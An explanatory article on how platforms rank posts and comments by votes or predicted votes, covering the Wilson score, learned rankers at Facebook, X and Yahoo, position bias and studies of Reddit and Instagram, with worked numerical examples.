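# Feedback loops when platforms rank posts and comments by predicted votes

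## From counting votes to predicting them

Many online forums, social networks and news sites let readers vote for or against posts and comments, and use those votes to decide what to show the next reader first. Older systems count the votes. Newer ones often use a model trained on records of what people liked before to predict which items a given viewer will like. In both cases, people vote only on what they have seen, and what they saw depended on an earlier ranking, so the votes partly reflect past rankings. Engineers call this a feedback loop, because the system's output comes back to it as input.

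The result is usually called popularity bias, a tendency to favour already popular items more than their quality warrants. Several largely unrelated mechanisms produce it, and the simplest requires no machine learning.

### A thread about a beetle

Suppose someone posts a photograph of a striped beetle on a forum at 9:00 a.m. and asks what it is. At 9:05, another user replies with a joke. At 10:00, someone names a species that is close but wrong, and at 1:30 p.m. an entomologist corrects it. By 2:00, the joke has 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes, the first identification has 10 upvotes and 1 downvote, and the correction has 1 upvote.

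Each of these taps is a vote, and the term here also covers likes on platforms that offer no way to disapprove. The ranker is the rule or model that orders the comments. When the page shows a comment to a viewer, the comment gets one impression, whether or not the viewer reads it. A comment's exposure is the number of people who get to read it. Suppose 200 people an hour open the thread, all of them read the top comment, and 20 get far enough to read the bottom one. If the page loads every comment, both get 200 impressions an hour, but the top comment has ten times the exposure.

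The simplest ranker sorts by net score, which is upvotes minus downvotes. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, described this as its default order for answers in *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009). Reddit displays the same kind of score beside each comment. Its threads are trees, in which every comment replies either to the post or to another comment, and the ranker compares a comment only with its siblings, the other replies to the same parent. Medvedev, Lambiotte and Delvenne (2018) explain in *The anatomy of Reddit* that Reddit also takes age into account when ranking posts, so that newer posts displace older ones in the feed. A pure net score ignores age, so a comment loses points only when people downvote it.

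That gives the joke an advantage that the entomologist cannot easily overcome. An item's quality is how well it would do, by a stated standard, if exposure and displayed scores played no part. Suppose the standard is net votes per hundred readers, and the joke earns 2 while the correction earns 10, making the correction five times as good. But the joke sits at the top with 200 readers an hour and gains 4 points, while the correction sits at the bottom with 20 readers and gains 2. The gap grows by 2 points every hour, so the correction will never reach the top if nothing else changes. The joke stays there mainly because it got there first. Researchers call the extra votes an item gets from a high position "position bias".

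### Reddit's "best" sort

In *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* (February 2009), Miller criticised the two obvious ways to rank by votes. Sorting by net score favours items with many votes, so an item with 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative ratings beats one with 600 and 400, despite having a smaller share of positive ratings. Sorting by that share instead lets an item with two positive ratings and no negative ones beat an item with a hundred positive and one negative. Miller proposed sorting by a cautious estimate of the share, using a formula that the statistician Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927.

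The idea is to treat the votes so far as a sample. Behind the sample lies a true share, the fraction of upvotes the comment would settle at if votes of the same kind kept coming in. Wilson's method collects every value of the true share that is compatible with the sample, meaning every value that lies within a chosen number of standard errors, *z*, of the observed share. Those values form an interval, and the ranker sorts by its lower end:

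$$
W = \frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}
$$

Here *p̂* is the observed share of upvotes and *n* is the total number of upvotes and downvotes. Miller suggests *z* = 1.96, which corresponds to a 95% confidence interval. Across many samples, about 95% of intervals built this way contain the true share.

The entomologist's correction has one upvote and no downvotes, so *p̂* = 1 and *n* = 1. The numerator is 1 + 1.92 − 1.92 = 1, the denominator is 4.84, and the score is about 0.21. The joke has 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes, so *p̂* = 0.667 and *n* = 60. The numerator is 0.667 + 0.032 − 0.124 = 0.575, the denominator is 1.064, and the score is about 0.54. Each of the three rules orders the thread differently.

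| Comment | Up | Down | Net score | Share of upvotes | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 40 | 20 | 20 | 67% | 0.54 |
| First identification | 10 | 1 | 9 | 91% | 0.62 |
| Entomologist's correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0.21 |

By October 2009 Reddit had adopted the method for comments, under the name "best". (Its code used a smaller *z*, about 1.28, which penalizes new comments less but ranks these three in the same order.) Randall Munroe, the *xkcd* cartoonist, explained the change in a guest post for Reddit that Stack Overflow quoted at length. Munroe used the example in the table, where ten upvotes and one downvote can be enough evidence to rank a comment above another with 40 and 20. Munroe argued that if this ranking is wrong, it will soon be corrected, because a comment near the top quickly collects the votes that reveal the mistake.

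The method spread to other sites, including, according to Miller, Yelp and Digg. Stack Overflow decided against it. A question there rarely drew more than 30 answers, voting was much lighter than on Reddit, and users lost reputation points for downvoting, so downvotes were probably scarcer. Another concern was that readers who saw a lower number above a higher one might think the page was broken.

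The Wilson score accounts for small samples, so a lucky first vote no longer sends a comment to the top. A large number of mixed votes no longer keeps one there either. The score also helps late comments. A comment with only upvotes scores *n*/(*n* + 3.84), which passes 0.54 at the fifth upvote. The correction therefore needs four more upvotes to overtake the joke as it stands at two o'clock, whereas under net score it needs twenty, and the joke's score keeps changing.

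But readers have to cast those four upvotes, and the formula has no way to find readers. Munroe's argument about self-correction holds for comments ranked too high, but a comment ranked too low gets few votes or none, so the error can persist indefinitely. In the code Miller published, an item with no votes scores zero, and the formula also gives zero to an item with only downvotes, so a comment nobody opened ranks level with one that everyone disliked. Unopened comments are common on busy threads. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, note that Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments by default, while popular posts often drew thousands.

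The developers of Lemmy, an open-source forum program similar to Reddit, say they rejected the Wilson sort because it ignores time, so early comments collect the upvotes and newer ones stay at the bottom unseen. They cite Max Woolf's analysis of Reddit threads, which found, as reported by Gizmodo, that the first comment posted was also the top comment in about 17% of threads, and one of the first five was on top in 56%. Those figures do not separate the effect of posting early from whatever else sets early commenters apart, but they show that the "best" sort had not put early and late comments on an equal footing.

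One fix is to include age in the formula. Hacker News, a technology forum, roughly divides net score by (*h* + 2)^1.8, where *h* is the item's age in hours, according to *Comment ranking algorithms* (2020). An item with three net votes after two hours then outranks one with twenty after twelve. The article also compared the formulas in a simulated thread with 240 visitors, a tenth of whom wrote comments while the rest read from the top and voted. The Hacker News formula produced 0.90 upvotes per visitor, plain net score 0.85 and Reddit's formula 0.84. The last difference is small and depends on invented reading habits, but it makes sense that a formula that is cautious about small vote counts would do worse, because a good new comment has few votes. Even with age included, a formula based only on age and votes cannot distinguish a promising new comment from a worthless one, since any comment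 with zero net votes scores zero.

### Why platforms turned to prediction

LinkedIn had the same problem after it began putting the comments with the most likes and replies first in 2016. Social Media Today reported that the company found good comments were buried because they lacked early likes, and that early comments had an unfair advantage because they had more time to collect likes. In 2017, LinkedIn introduced a machine-learned model with nearly 100 inputs, or features, including the viewer's connection to the commenter, the hashtags in the comment, and the likes and replies on the commenter's earlier comments.

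A model of this kind can score a comment before anyone has voted on it. In the beetle thread, it could use the fact that the correction is on topic and that its writer has posted well-received answers before. It uses such features to compute a predicted vote, which is an estimate of the probability that a viewer will upvote or like the comment. The Wilson score instead estimates the share of upvotes among people who vote, so it leaves out readers who don't vote. In 2009, Miller noted that many people who find something mediocre never bother to rate it, and suggested that positive ratings per page view might work better for a "top rated" list.

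Prediction also lets platforms show each viewer a different order. Sorting by vote count gives everyone the same order, although an amateur entomologist and someone looking for jokes may want different comments at the top. Social Media Today reported that Reddit moved its home feed of posts to a machine-learned order based on each user's activity. It also reported that LinkedIn announced in 2026 that it would order comments by their relevance to each user, using professional interests and connections.

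A model can also weigh many signals at once, which is hard to do by hand. Yahoo's news, finance and sports pages once ranked comments with a formula whose weights were set by staff. Vespa's *Serving article comments using reinforcement learning of a neural net* describes how the team replaced the formula with a neural network, a model with many adjustable weights, and retrained it every hour on logs of what readers did. Average time spent on the comments rose by 20%. Such predictions are now common. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, found that most large platforms rank mainly by a weighted sum of predicted probabilities that the user will like, share, comment and so on. Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system*, updated in April 2026, lists the chance that a viewer will like a comment among the predictions used to order comments on Facebook.

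### Two loops

The *counting loop* works on a single item. Votes raise the item's rank, the higher rank brings it more readers, and some of those readers add votes. The joke in the beetle thread benefits from this loop under net score and, less strongly, under the Wilson sort. The loop doesn't need a model that learns, and the lead it gives one comment doesn't carry over to others, so all comments on the next photograph start with no votes.

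In the *training loop*, a ranker decides what people see, engineers train the next version on their votes, and that version predicts votes for items that did not exist when those votes were cast. Suppose a forum has for months shown jokes above identifications. Its logs will hold many upvotes for jokes and few for identifications, partly because few people scrolled down to the identifications. A model trained carelessly on those logs will predict more votes for jokes in general, and it may put the first joke under tomorrow's photograph on top before anyone has voted. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) describes such a loop at the image-sharing site, where the model in service strongly affected the training examples for its successors.

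Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, make a similar but more general distinction between decisions that change the inputs a model receives and decisions that change the data engineers use to retrain it. One platform can have both loops at once. Facebook's prediction of whether a viewer will like a comment takes the comment's existing likes as an input, so a learned ranker can contain a counting loop. Engineers can still stop either loop without stopping the other. If they stop retraining the model but leave vote counts among its inputs, only the counting loop continues. Removing the vote counts stops that loop, but the training loop continues as long as engineers keep retraining the model on votes that its own rankings produced.

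## How a vote-predicting ranker works and where past votes enter

To replace a voting formula with a learned ranker, a site first has to collect examples. Suppose the forum with the beetle thread starts logging its impressions. Each time it shows a comment to someone, it saves a row with the viewer, the comment, what the site knew about both at that moment, and whether the viewer went on to upvote. That last entry is the label, the answer that the model will learn to predict. Two people who open the thread just after two o'clock might leave these rows:

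| Viewer | Comment | Upvotes when shown | Names a species? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Joke | 40 | No | Upvoted |
| First | Correction | 1 | Yes | Not upvoted |
| Second | Joke | 41 | No | Not upvoted |
| Second | Correction | 1 | Yes | Not upvoted |

The label "not upvoted" covers both a reader who was unimpressed and a visitor who never scrolled that far. The site can distinguish the two only if it also records what appeared on the screen.

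### From a row in a log to a place on the page

Upvote counts and the mention of a species are inputs. Logistic regression, one of the simplest models, multiplies each input by an adjustable number, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total, *z*, into a probability:

$$
p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}
$$

During training, a program compares each prediction with its label and computes a penalty. If *p* is the predicted chance of an upvote, the penalty is −ln *p* for an impression that drew an upvote and −ln(1 − *p*) for one that did not. An upvote predicted at 1% adds a penalty of 4.6, while one predicted at 50% adds 0.7. The program then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total penalty. Large platforms use neural networks, which can pick up combinations of inputs, but they are trained on the same principle.

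Suppose that training on many threads settles on

$$
z = -5 + 0.3\,\ln(1+u) + 0.2\,s
$$

where *u* is the number of upvotes so far and *s* is 1 if the comment names a species and 0 if it doesn't. The joke, with 40 upvotes, gets a predicted vote of 2.0%. The correction, with one, gets 1.0%.

The site can train the model to predict other actions in the same way, such as replying to a comment or reporting it. It then needs a single number to sort by, and the usual choice is a weighted sum:

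$$
\text{score} = \sum_{a} w_a \, P(a)
$$

*P*(*a*) is the predicted probability that this viewer will take action *a*, and *w*ₐ is the weight of that action. The model supplies the probabilities, but people at the company usually choose the weights. With invented weights of 1 for an upvote, 5 for a reply and −100 for a report, the thread might come out like this:

| Comment | P(upvote) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score |
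|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.020 + 0.010 − 0.010 = 0.020 |
| Correction | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.00001 | 0.010 + 0.030 − 0.001 = 0.039 |

The correction now ranks first, although the joke would rank first on predicted upvotes alone. However, if each viewer has a 1.2% chance of replying to the earlier, mistaken identification, mostly to say that it is wrong, the reply weight adds 0.06 to its score and puts it above both the correction and the joke.

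Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that in a weighted sum, whatever the weights, enough of one predicted action can make up for a lack of another. A post can therefore rank high on expected likes even if hardly anyone will reply to it or quote it. They rebuilt the ranker that X, then called Twitter, published in 2023 and ran it in a simulation based on posts about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did not reduce the advantage of posts linking to low-credibility sites, and sometimes increased it. Scaling down the scores of posts with few predicted replies and quotes cut the low-credibility posts' share of exposure by up to about 8%. The result comes from simulated readers, but it suggests that the choice of a sum matters as well as the choice of weights.

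After sorting, the site shows the thread, and every new impression adds a row to the log for the next round of training.

### Votes as labels and as inputs

Past votes affect the ranking in three ways. They serve as training labels, can also be inputs, and shape the model's internal descriptions of posts, comments and people.

Every vote-predicting ranker uses the first route, because it learns from the labels. On the earlier figures for the beetle thread, and if nobody downvotes, the joke and the correction each get 200 impressions an hour, from which the joke collects 4 upvotes and the correction 2. A model fitted to that data learns to expect upvote rates of 2% and 1%, even though people who read the correction upvote it five times as often as people who read the joke upvote the joke. The model's estimates of upvotes per impression are accurate, but most of the correction's impressions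 went to people who never saw it.

Vote counts used as inputs have a more immediate effect. In the model above, raising only the correction's count from 1 to 40 lifts its predicted vote from 1.0% to 2.4%, above the joke's. The counting loop therefore operates inside this model too. Engineers still have a good reason to include the count, because it reflects the judgments of people who read the comment, and text analysis can't fully replace those.

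A like count is more informative when the model also has the number of people who could have added to it. Meta lists both a Facebook comment's likes and its views as signals for predicting the probability that a viewer will like it, so the model could learn to treat 40 likes from 400 views differently from 40 likes from 40,000. That would remove some of the advantage of exposure if a "view" means that the comment appeared on someone's screen, but Meta does not define the term. Meta also lists the time between the post and the comment. A model could use this signal to adjust for a comment's late arrival, but it could also learn that late comments rarely get likes and rank them lower.

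The predicted like is only part of Facebook's score. Meta also describes predictions of whether a comment breaks the rules, whether it adds something to the conversation, and whether it will draw meaningful replies. The last of these uses the number of people who have already replied, so replies can lead to more replies, much as likes lead to more likes. The prediction of whether a comment adds something uses signals such as relevance to the post, humour and a respectful tone, and Meta lists no vote counts for it. The system can also put the viewer's own comments, those of friends and those of the post's author at the top before it scores the rest.

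The equivalent document for Instagram, Meta's *Instagram Comments AI system*, updated in April 2026, describes five predictions: whether the viewer will report a comment, delete one from their own post, reply, scroll past, or like. A comment's existing likes are among the signals for the last three. The other signals listed for predicting a like mostly concern the viewer's habits, such as how often they like comments and how long those comments were. These habits are the same for every comment under a post, so they can't change the order unless the model combines them with information about the comments. The like count is the only such information listed, but the list is incomplete, and the model presumably also receives at least the length of each comment.

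### How much Instagram's comments differ between viewers

Personalization could weaken the counting loop, because no single comment would get everyone's attention if every viewer saw a different selection. In *You See It, They Don't*, Nutakki, Kempermann and Weber (2026) made a first attempt to measure this personalization on Instagram. They created four accounts, one for each combination of gender (male or female) and party (Democrat or Republican). Each account followed politicians of its party but never liked, shared or commented on anything. Every account opened the same 200 posts, half of them from news outlets, once through a connection in New York and once through one in Texas. The researchers recorded the top comments visible without scrolling, up to ten per post.

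On average, 12% of the comments in any two of these eight collections appeared in only one of them, so two lists of ten would each contain about one comment that the other lacks. Holding other factors constant, this share was an estimated 6% for news posts and 17% for other posts. It was higher for posts with more comments. Gender, party and location changed it by only a few percentage points.

The order varied much more. In a preliminary check of comments that appeared in both of two collections, about half of those on news posts and 70% of those on other posts had a different rank. However, this measure counts any change in rank, so moving one comment from tenth to first counts as a change for all ten.

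The low figure for which comments appeared may be due more to the accounts than to Instagram. Several of the signals Meta lists for predicting a like describe what the viewer liked before, and these accounts had liked nothing. Nutakki and colleagues acknowledge that the system had little information about them. No account repeated its visit from the same location, so the study can't separate personalization from changes that one viewer would see on reloading the page. At least for people new to Instagram, the top comments seem to be largely the same, and these people's votes go to the same small group of comments.

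### Votes stored in learned representations

A model can use past votes on other items to score an item that has none. Many rankers represent each viewer and each item by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. To estimate how well a viewer and an item match, the system multiplies the corresponding numbers in their embeddings and adds the results, an operation called the dot product. Suppose a viewer's embedding is (0.2, 0.9), a joke's is (0.8, 0.1) and an insect photograph's is (0.1, 0.8). The joke scores 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 and the photograph scores 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.74, so the system ranks the photograph higher. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and the individual numbers seldom have a clear meaning.

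Votes and other actions determine those numbers. TikTok's *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), which is unrelated to the company X, describes the standard training method before proposing an alternative. The standard method pulls a viewer's embedding towards the items that the viewer chose and pushes it away from other items, usually picked at random. If the item embeddings are also learned this way, an item that nobody has seen is never pulled towards any viewer.

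Authors and text can have embeddings too. If a forum's old ranking kept one commenter near the top for a year, that person's embedding was trained on many upvotes, and their next comment starts with a high predicted vote. The same can happen to a style of writing, because a language model turns a comment's text into an embedding and the ranker learns which kinds of text drew upvotes in the logs. The training loop can therefore favour a new comment while its displayed vote count is still zero.

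X has gone further in this direction than most platforms that describe their systems. In the documentation for its open-source code, X (2026) says it removed every hand-engineered feature from the ranker behind its "For You" feed. A transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots, receives the candidate posts and the viewer's history of likes, replies, shares and other actions, and predicts how likely the viewer is to take each of a list of actions. When scoring a post, the model can use the viewer's history but not the other candidates, so the score doesn't depend on which posts it competes with.

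### What X's weights multiply

X released the first version of this code on January 20, 2026, ten days after Elon Musk promised it, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). By May the documentation listed 15 predicted actions and gave the score as a weighted sum, with negative weights for actions such as blocking and reporting. X published the working values of the weights on August 13. The August figures below come from a marketing agency's transcription of the code, *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). The early December figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an account of each release by a user named Mick.

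| Predicted action | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| Replying, if author and viewer follow each other | 20 | 20 |
| Sending the post in a private message | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Liking | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Marking "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Reporting | −234 | −234 |

Other replies had a weight of 5 in August. Li and Gao note that in the 2023 version, these replies had a weight of 13.5 and likes had a weight of 0.5.

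*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, explains that these weights multiply the chance that the current viewer will do something, and that the formula contains no count of what other people have done. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 1 in 100,000 chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 and the report subtracts about 0.002. Many people misread the weights when they came out. One news report, Antipov (2026), was headlined *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). Others divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

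According to a comment in the code, the weights reflect how rare an action is as well as how much X values it. Suppose a viewer likes one post in 50 and copies the link of one in 5,000. The predicted like contributes 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, and the predicted copy contributes 20 × 0.0002 = 0.004. The predicted copy would therefore affect this viewer's feed less than the predicted like, despite its much larger weight.

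The order changes again after the sum. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code multiplied the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. It gave an author's second post 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%. It also reserved a slot for a post that few people had seen.

Other people's votes still affect ranking on X, even though the formula doesn't include vote counts. They supply the training labels and shape what the model has learned about viewers and posts. X also lists a component that fetches a post's engagement counts, and Mick reports that a post's first like, and later its thirty-second, each give strangers another way to find it. If that reading is right, votes help decide which posts the model scores.

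### Yahoo's comment ranker

Yahoo's team wanted its neural network to rank comments so that readers would find them interesting. It could not measure interest directly, so it used a combination of time spent on the comments and actions such as replies, upvotes and downvotes. According to Vespa, the open-source search engine that stores and ranks the comments, the team could not train on simple labels because the logs contain no correct answers. Nobody knows how much interest the best possible list of comments under an article would have drawn.

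The team used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries variations and keeps what works. For each request, a sampling algorithm altered the order of the comments before showing them to the reader. The system logged the altered order and the reader's behaviour, and the team used these logs to retrain the model every hour. Without the alterations, the logs would have mostly covered responses to the order the current model scored highest, with little data on other orders for comparison.

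The network was tiny by present standards. Its published configuration passes nine inputs through two layers of nine units to produce a single score, using 190 adjustable numbers. The available inputs covered the comment's text, its author's reputation, and users' interactions with the comment. Yahoo stored each author's reputation in one place and applied it to all of that person's comments, so a change affected them all at once. Vespa does not specify whether votes fed into the reputation, but if they did, an upvote on one comment would also have helped the author's other comments.

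Some articles had hundreds of thousands of comments, too many for the network to score on each visit. A formula called "freshnessRank", which needed less computation, therefore first selected up to 2,000 comments on each of the machines holding them. The network reordered only those, so it could not promote a comment the formula had left out, however good it was.

The 20% rise in time spent shows that the new ranker did better than the old hand-set weights on part of what the team trained it to increase. It is weaker evidence that the comments improved, since people also spend time on quarrels. Vespa doesn't report results for upvotes separately. It also doesn't compare the network with the altered orders, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from each.

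### What the companies do not disclose

In a ranker of this kind, "weight" can mean either the number that multiplies a predicted like in the final sum or the influence of an input, such as a comment's existing likes, on that prediction. X has published the first kind of weight. Meta has published neither kind for its comment rankers, and says their models and signals change frequently. So nobody outside Meta can tell whether a comment's existing likes largely determine its rank on Facebook or only break ties.

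European law requires slightly more openness than this suggests. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, and it lets approved researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) point out in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that the act does not mention source code. They examined the code that X published in 2025, before the current release, and found 13 places where it depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had withheld. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Outsiders also cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

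The 2026 releases filled some of those gaps, notably the weights, but these go out of date quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted after the 2023 release that platforms often adjust their weights, and that Twitter had already changed its published file once. X changed its weight for "not interested" four times between August and December 2026.

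Even the current weights would not show what the model learned from its labels. A commentator in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from January 2026, argued that Musk does not need to have a political slant written into the code, because a model trained on likes and replies will learn by itself that anger holds people's attention. The published code is not enough to check whether that is true of X, because the model released for outsiders to run is a two-layer miniature whose predictions may differ from the full model's. Someone with access to the full model, or to Meta's, could measure the influence of past votes by scoring the same comment twice, once with 4 likes and once with 400, and comparing the predictions. Neither company's documentation includes such a test.

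## Position on the page decides who gets to vote

In the beetle thread, the joke stayed above a correction that its readers liked five times as much, because ten times as many people read the joke. The examination model, which comes from research on search engines, describes this by splitting an upvote into two steps. The viewer first has to read the item, and then has to like it enough to upvote it. For an item at rank *k*, the probability that a viewer upvotes it is

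$$
P(\text{upvote}) = P(\text{read at rank } k) \times P(\text{upvote once read})
$$

The first factor depends on an item's position on the page and is the source of position bias. The second depends on the item itself and can serve as a measure of its quality, if quality means the share of readers who upvote it.

### Two comments and 1,000 viewers

Suppose 80% of viewers read the comment in the top slot and 20% read the one below it. Comment A gets an upvote from 10% of its readers and comment B from 30%. Whichever comment starts on top leads after 1,000 viewers: A by 80 upvotes to 60, or B by 240 to 20.

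| Comment on top | Readers of A | Votes for A | Readers of B | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 80 | 200 | 60 |
| B | 200 | 20 | 800 | 240 |

If the site sorts by votes, whichever comment starts on top stays there. With A on top, the weaker comment extends its lead over B by 20 votes for every thousand viewers. B can overtake A only if more than 40% of B's 200 readers upvote it, because A gets 80 votes. In general, the lower comment overtakes only if its advantage in quality is a larger multiple than the upper comment's advantage in readers. Here the top slot has four times the readers, and B is only three times as good. If 30% of viewers read the second slot, B would get 90 votes and take the lead.

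Reddit's "best" sort would still rank A above B. If nobody downvotes, A's Wilson score is 0.95 and B's is 0.94. A model that predicts upvotes per impression would also keep A first, with 8% for A and 6% for B.

### How one early vote can settle the order

Luck can decide which comment starts on top. Suppose A and B appear at the same moment with no votes, and the site shuffles tied comments for each viewer. Assume for simplicity that nobody upvotes both. During the tie, each comment is on top for half the viewers on average, so half the viewers read it. A viewer then has a 5% chance of upvoting A and a 15% chance of upvoting B. A, the weaker comment, therefore has a one in four chance of getting the first vote and the top slot with it.

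From then on, A gains 8 votes per hundred viewers and B gains 6. B can still catch up by luck. If A is *n* votes ahead, the probability that B ever draws level is (6/8)^*n*, which is 75% for a lead of one vote, about 6% for a lead of ten and 0.3% for a lead of twenty.

With these numbers, A stays on top for good in one thread out of twelve, although B is three times as good. Starting from a tie, A takes the lead with probability 1/4 and then keeps it forever with probability 1/4, for a combined probability of 1/16. B takes the lead with probability 3/4. With B on top, B gains 24 votes per hundred viewers and A gains 2, so B keeps a one-vote lead forever with probability 11/12, for a combined probability of 11/16. Otherwise the comments tie again and the race restarts, so the odds of a permanent win remain 1 to 11 for A against B.

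The tie-breaking rule makes a large difference. A wins in 27% of threads if the site always puts A first in a tie, perhaps because someone posted it a few seconds earlier, but in only 2% if the site always puts B first.

A head start helps more than winning a tiebreak. If A is alone on the page for its first hundred viewers, it gets about eight votes on average, and B then has a 10% chance of ever matching A's total.

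### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes that an item's rank affects only whether people read it, and that the item itself affects only whether they like it. In practice, the rank and the item each affect both reading and liking.

Rankers commonly use a slightly different model of reading, which Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*. In this model, people go through a list in order and stop when they find something they want. If so, the number of people who read the second comment depends on the first. Many readers would stop after a complete answer at the top, but most would scroll past a feeble joke. Some items also draw the eye wherever they are, for example because they contain a picture.

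Rank can also change what people think of an item. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people clicked on highly ranked Google results regardless of their quality, because they trusted the ranking. A click is only a decision to read, so this does not prove that people are more likely to upvote a comment because it is on top. But if they are, moving A down would reduce its upvote rate as well as its readership. If an experiment changes a comment's rank and displayed score together, researchers can't tell which of them produced any extra votes.

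People who read far down a page probably differ from those who stop at the top. They may be more interested in the subject or more willing to vote. B's 30% is the upvote rate among people who reached the second comment. The rate might fall if everyone read B, and putting B first would then bring it fewer than 240 votes.

Medvedev and colleagues report research that found Reddit users mostly vote on posts after glancing at the title, without properly reading the content or the discussion. For posts, the first factor is therefore closer to the chance that someone notices the title than the chance that someone reads the post, and the second partly measures how appealing the title is.

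Even where the model holds, votes alone give only the product of the two factors. Sixty votes from 1,000 viewers could mean that 20% read the comment and 30% of those upvoted it, or that 60% read it and 10% of those upvoted it. To separate the two factors and correct for position bias, a site has to learn how reading changes with rank, for instance by showing the same comment in different places.

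### Why early comments collect more votes

An early comment is on the page for longer, and it is often higher up when later voters arrive. These two advantages are easy to confuse, but the first is considerable even without any ranking. Suppose ten equally good comments appear one after another, and ten upvotes arrive after each new comment, each going to a random comment among those already there. The first comment gets all of the first ten votes, about half of the next ten, a third of the ten after that, and so on. It ends up with about 29 of the 100 votes, while the fifth comment gets about 8 and the last gets 1.

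Ye and colleagues tried to measure how much of early replies' advantage remains after accounting for time on the page. They collected about 3.2 million direct replies to 96,123 posts in 11 Reddit communities for mental health support. Each post had at least ten direct replies. The researchers grouped the replies to each post by order of arrival and calculated each group's share of the upvotes. They then ran a simulation much like the example above, in which voters arrived evenly over time and each picked an available reply at random.

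Early replies had an advantage in the simulation, but it was larger in the real data, where the first 30% of replies collected more than their simulated share of the votes. Ye and colleagues think this is probably because voters pay more attention to highly ranked replies, which tend to be the early ones.

That is plausible, but the simulation probably understates the effect of timing, because real voters don't arrive evenly. In these communities, 93% of replies came within a day of the post. If votes clustered similarly, many people voted when there were only a few replies to choose from, which alone would give early replies more than their simulated share. Simulating voters who arrive at the pace of real readers would give a better estimate of how much the ranking added.

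Early replies did not get more votes because they were better, at least as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4. Ye and colleagues had the model rate every reply from 1 to 10 on seven criteria, including relevance, empathy and practical advice, and averaged the ratings. Replies from the first half hour scored lower than those from the second, and after the first hour the average barely changed. Readers may value things that the seven criteria miss, such as humour or getting any answer at all within minutes.

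How a platform breaks ties also matters. Ye and colleagues say that when two replies have the same number of upvotes, Reddit puts the earlier one first. Under that rule, the top tenth of replies under a post had lower average ratings than the next tenth. When the researchers instead ordered tied replies at random or put the newer one first, the top tenth had the higher average. They used final vote counts, so they could not capture the votes that replies would have gained or lost under a different rule. Changing the rule from the start could have a larger effect. Ties are most common when replies have few votes, which is also when luck can most easily decide the top slot in the example of A and B.

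### Links that failed the first time

Posts face the same problem more severely, because a new post competes with everything else in the feed. According to Medvedev and colleagues, Gilbert found that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the site's most popular links the first time someone submitted them. Each submission linked to the same page, so the page's quality cannot explain why one failed and another succeeded.

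Other things did change between submissions, though. Medvedev and colleagues also describe a study by Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec, who followed images that people submitted to Reddit nearly eight times each on average between 2008 and 2013. The community and the title both affected how well an image did. A new title that used the community's own vocabulary improved an image's chances. An image generally did poorly when someone posted it again in the same community, although this effect faded with time. Some of Gilbert's links may therefore have failed at first because of a dull title or the wrong audience.

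Gilbert's figure covers only links that eventually became popular on Reddit, so it doesn't measure the share of good links that never do. Suppose each submission of a good link had a 48% chance of success, and people kept resubmitting it until it succeeded. About 52% of the links would fail on the first attempt, but all of them would eventually become popular. The figure also leaves out good links that failed once and that nobody resubmitted. The finding suggests that a link's first reception on Reddit was an unreliable guide to how popular it could become.

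### The audit of r/popular

Posts that succeeded used to appear together on r/popular, a feed of trending posts from nearly all of Reddit's communities. Reddit does not publish the feed's full ranking formula, but everyone saw the posts in the same order, so outsiders could record each post's rank. Chan and colleagues saved the top 100 posts every two minutes from March 23, 2022 to February 8, 2023. They collected 134,661 posts and drew a random sample of 10,000. The sample covered 694 communities and included about 1.5 million observations, each recording one post at one moment. A post stayed in the top 100 for about six hours on average.

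The researchers used regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding the others constant. They looked at whether a post that had reached the top 50 was still there two minutes later, and whether a post moved up in that time. The table shows how the odds of each outcome differed when one factor was twice as large.

| Factor, when doubled | Odds of staying in the top 50 | Odds of moving up |
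|---|---|---|
| Votes in the last ten minutes | +161% | +15% |
| Comments in the last ten minutes | +19% | +7% |
| Total comments | +92% | −2% |
| Age of the post | −39% | +4% |
| Net score | −48% | −12% |

Recent votes were the best predictor that a post would rise, followed by recent comments. Posts with many total comments tended to keep their position, since a high total lowered the odds of moving in either direction, especially down.

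The result for net score looks odd, because one would expect upvotes to help. Chan and colleagues suspect that the score is related to something they did not measure. Another possibility is that, of two posts with the same number of recent votes, the one with the higher total got more of its votes earlier and may be past its peak. In any case, the model explains little of the movement between ranks.

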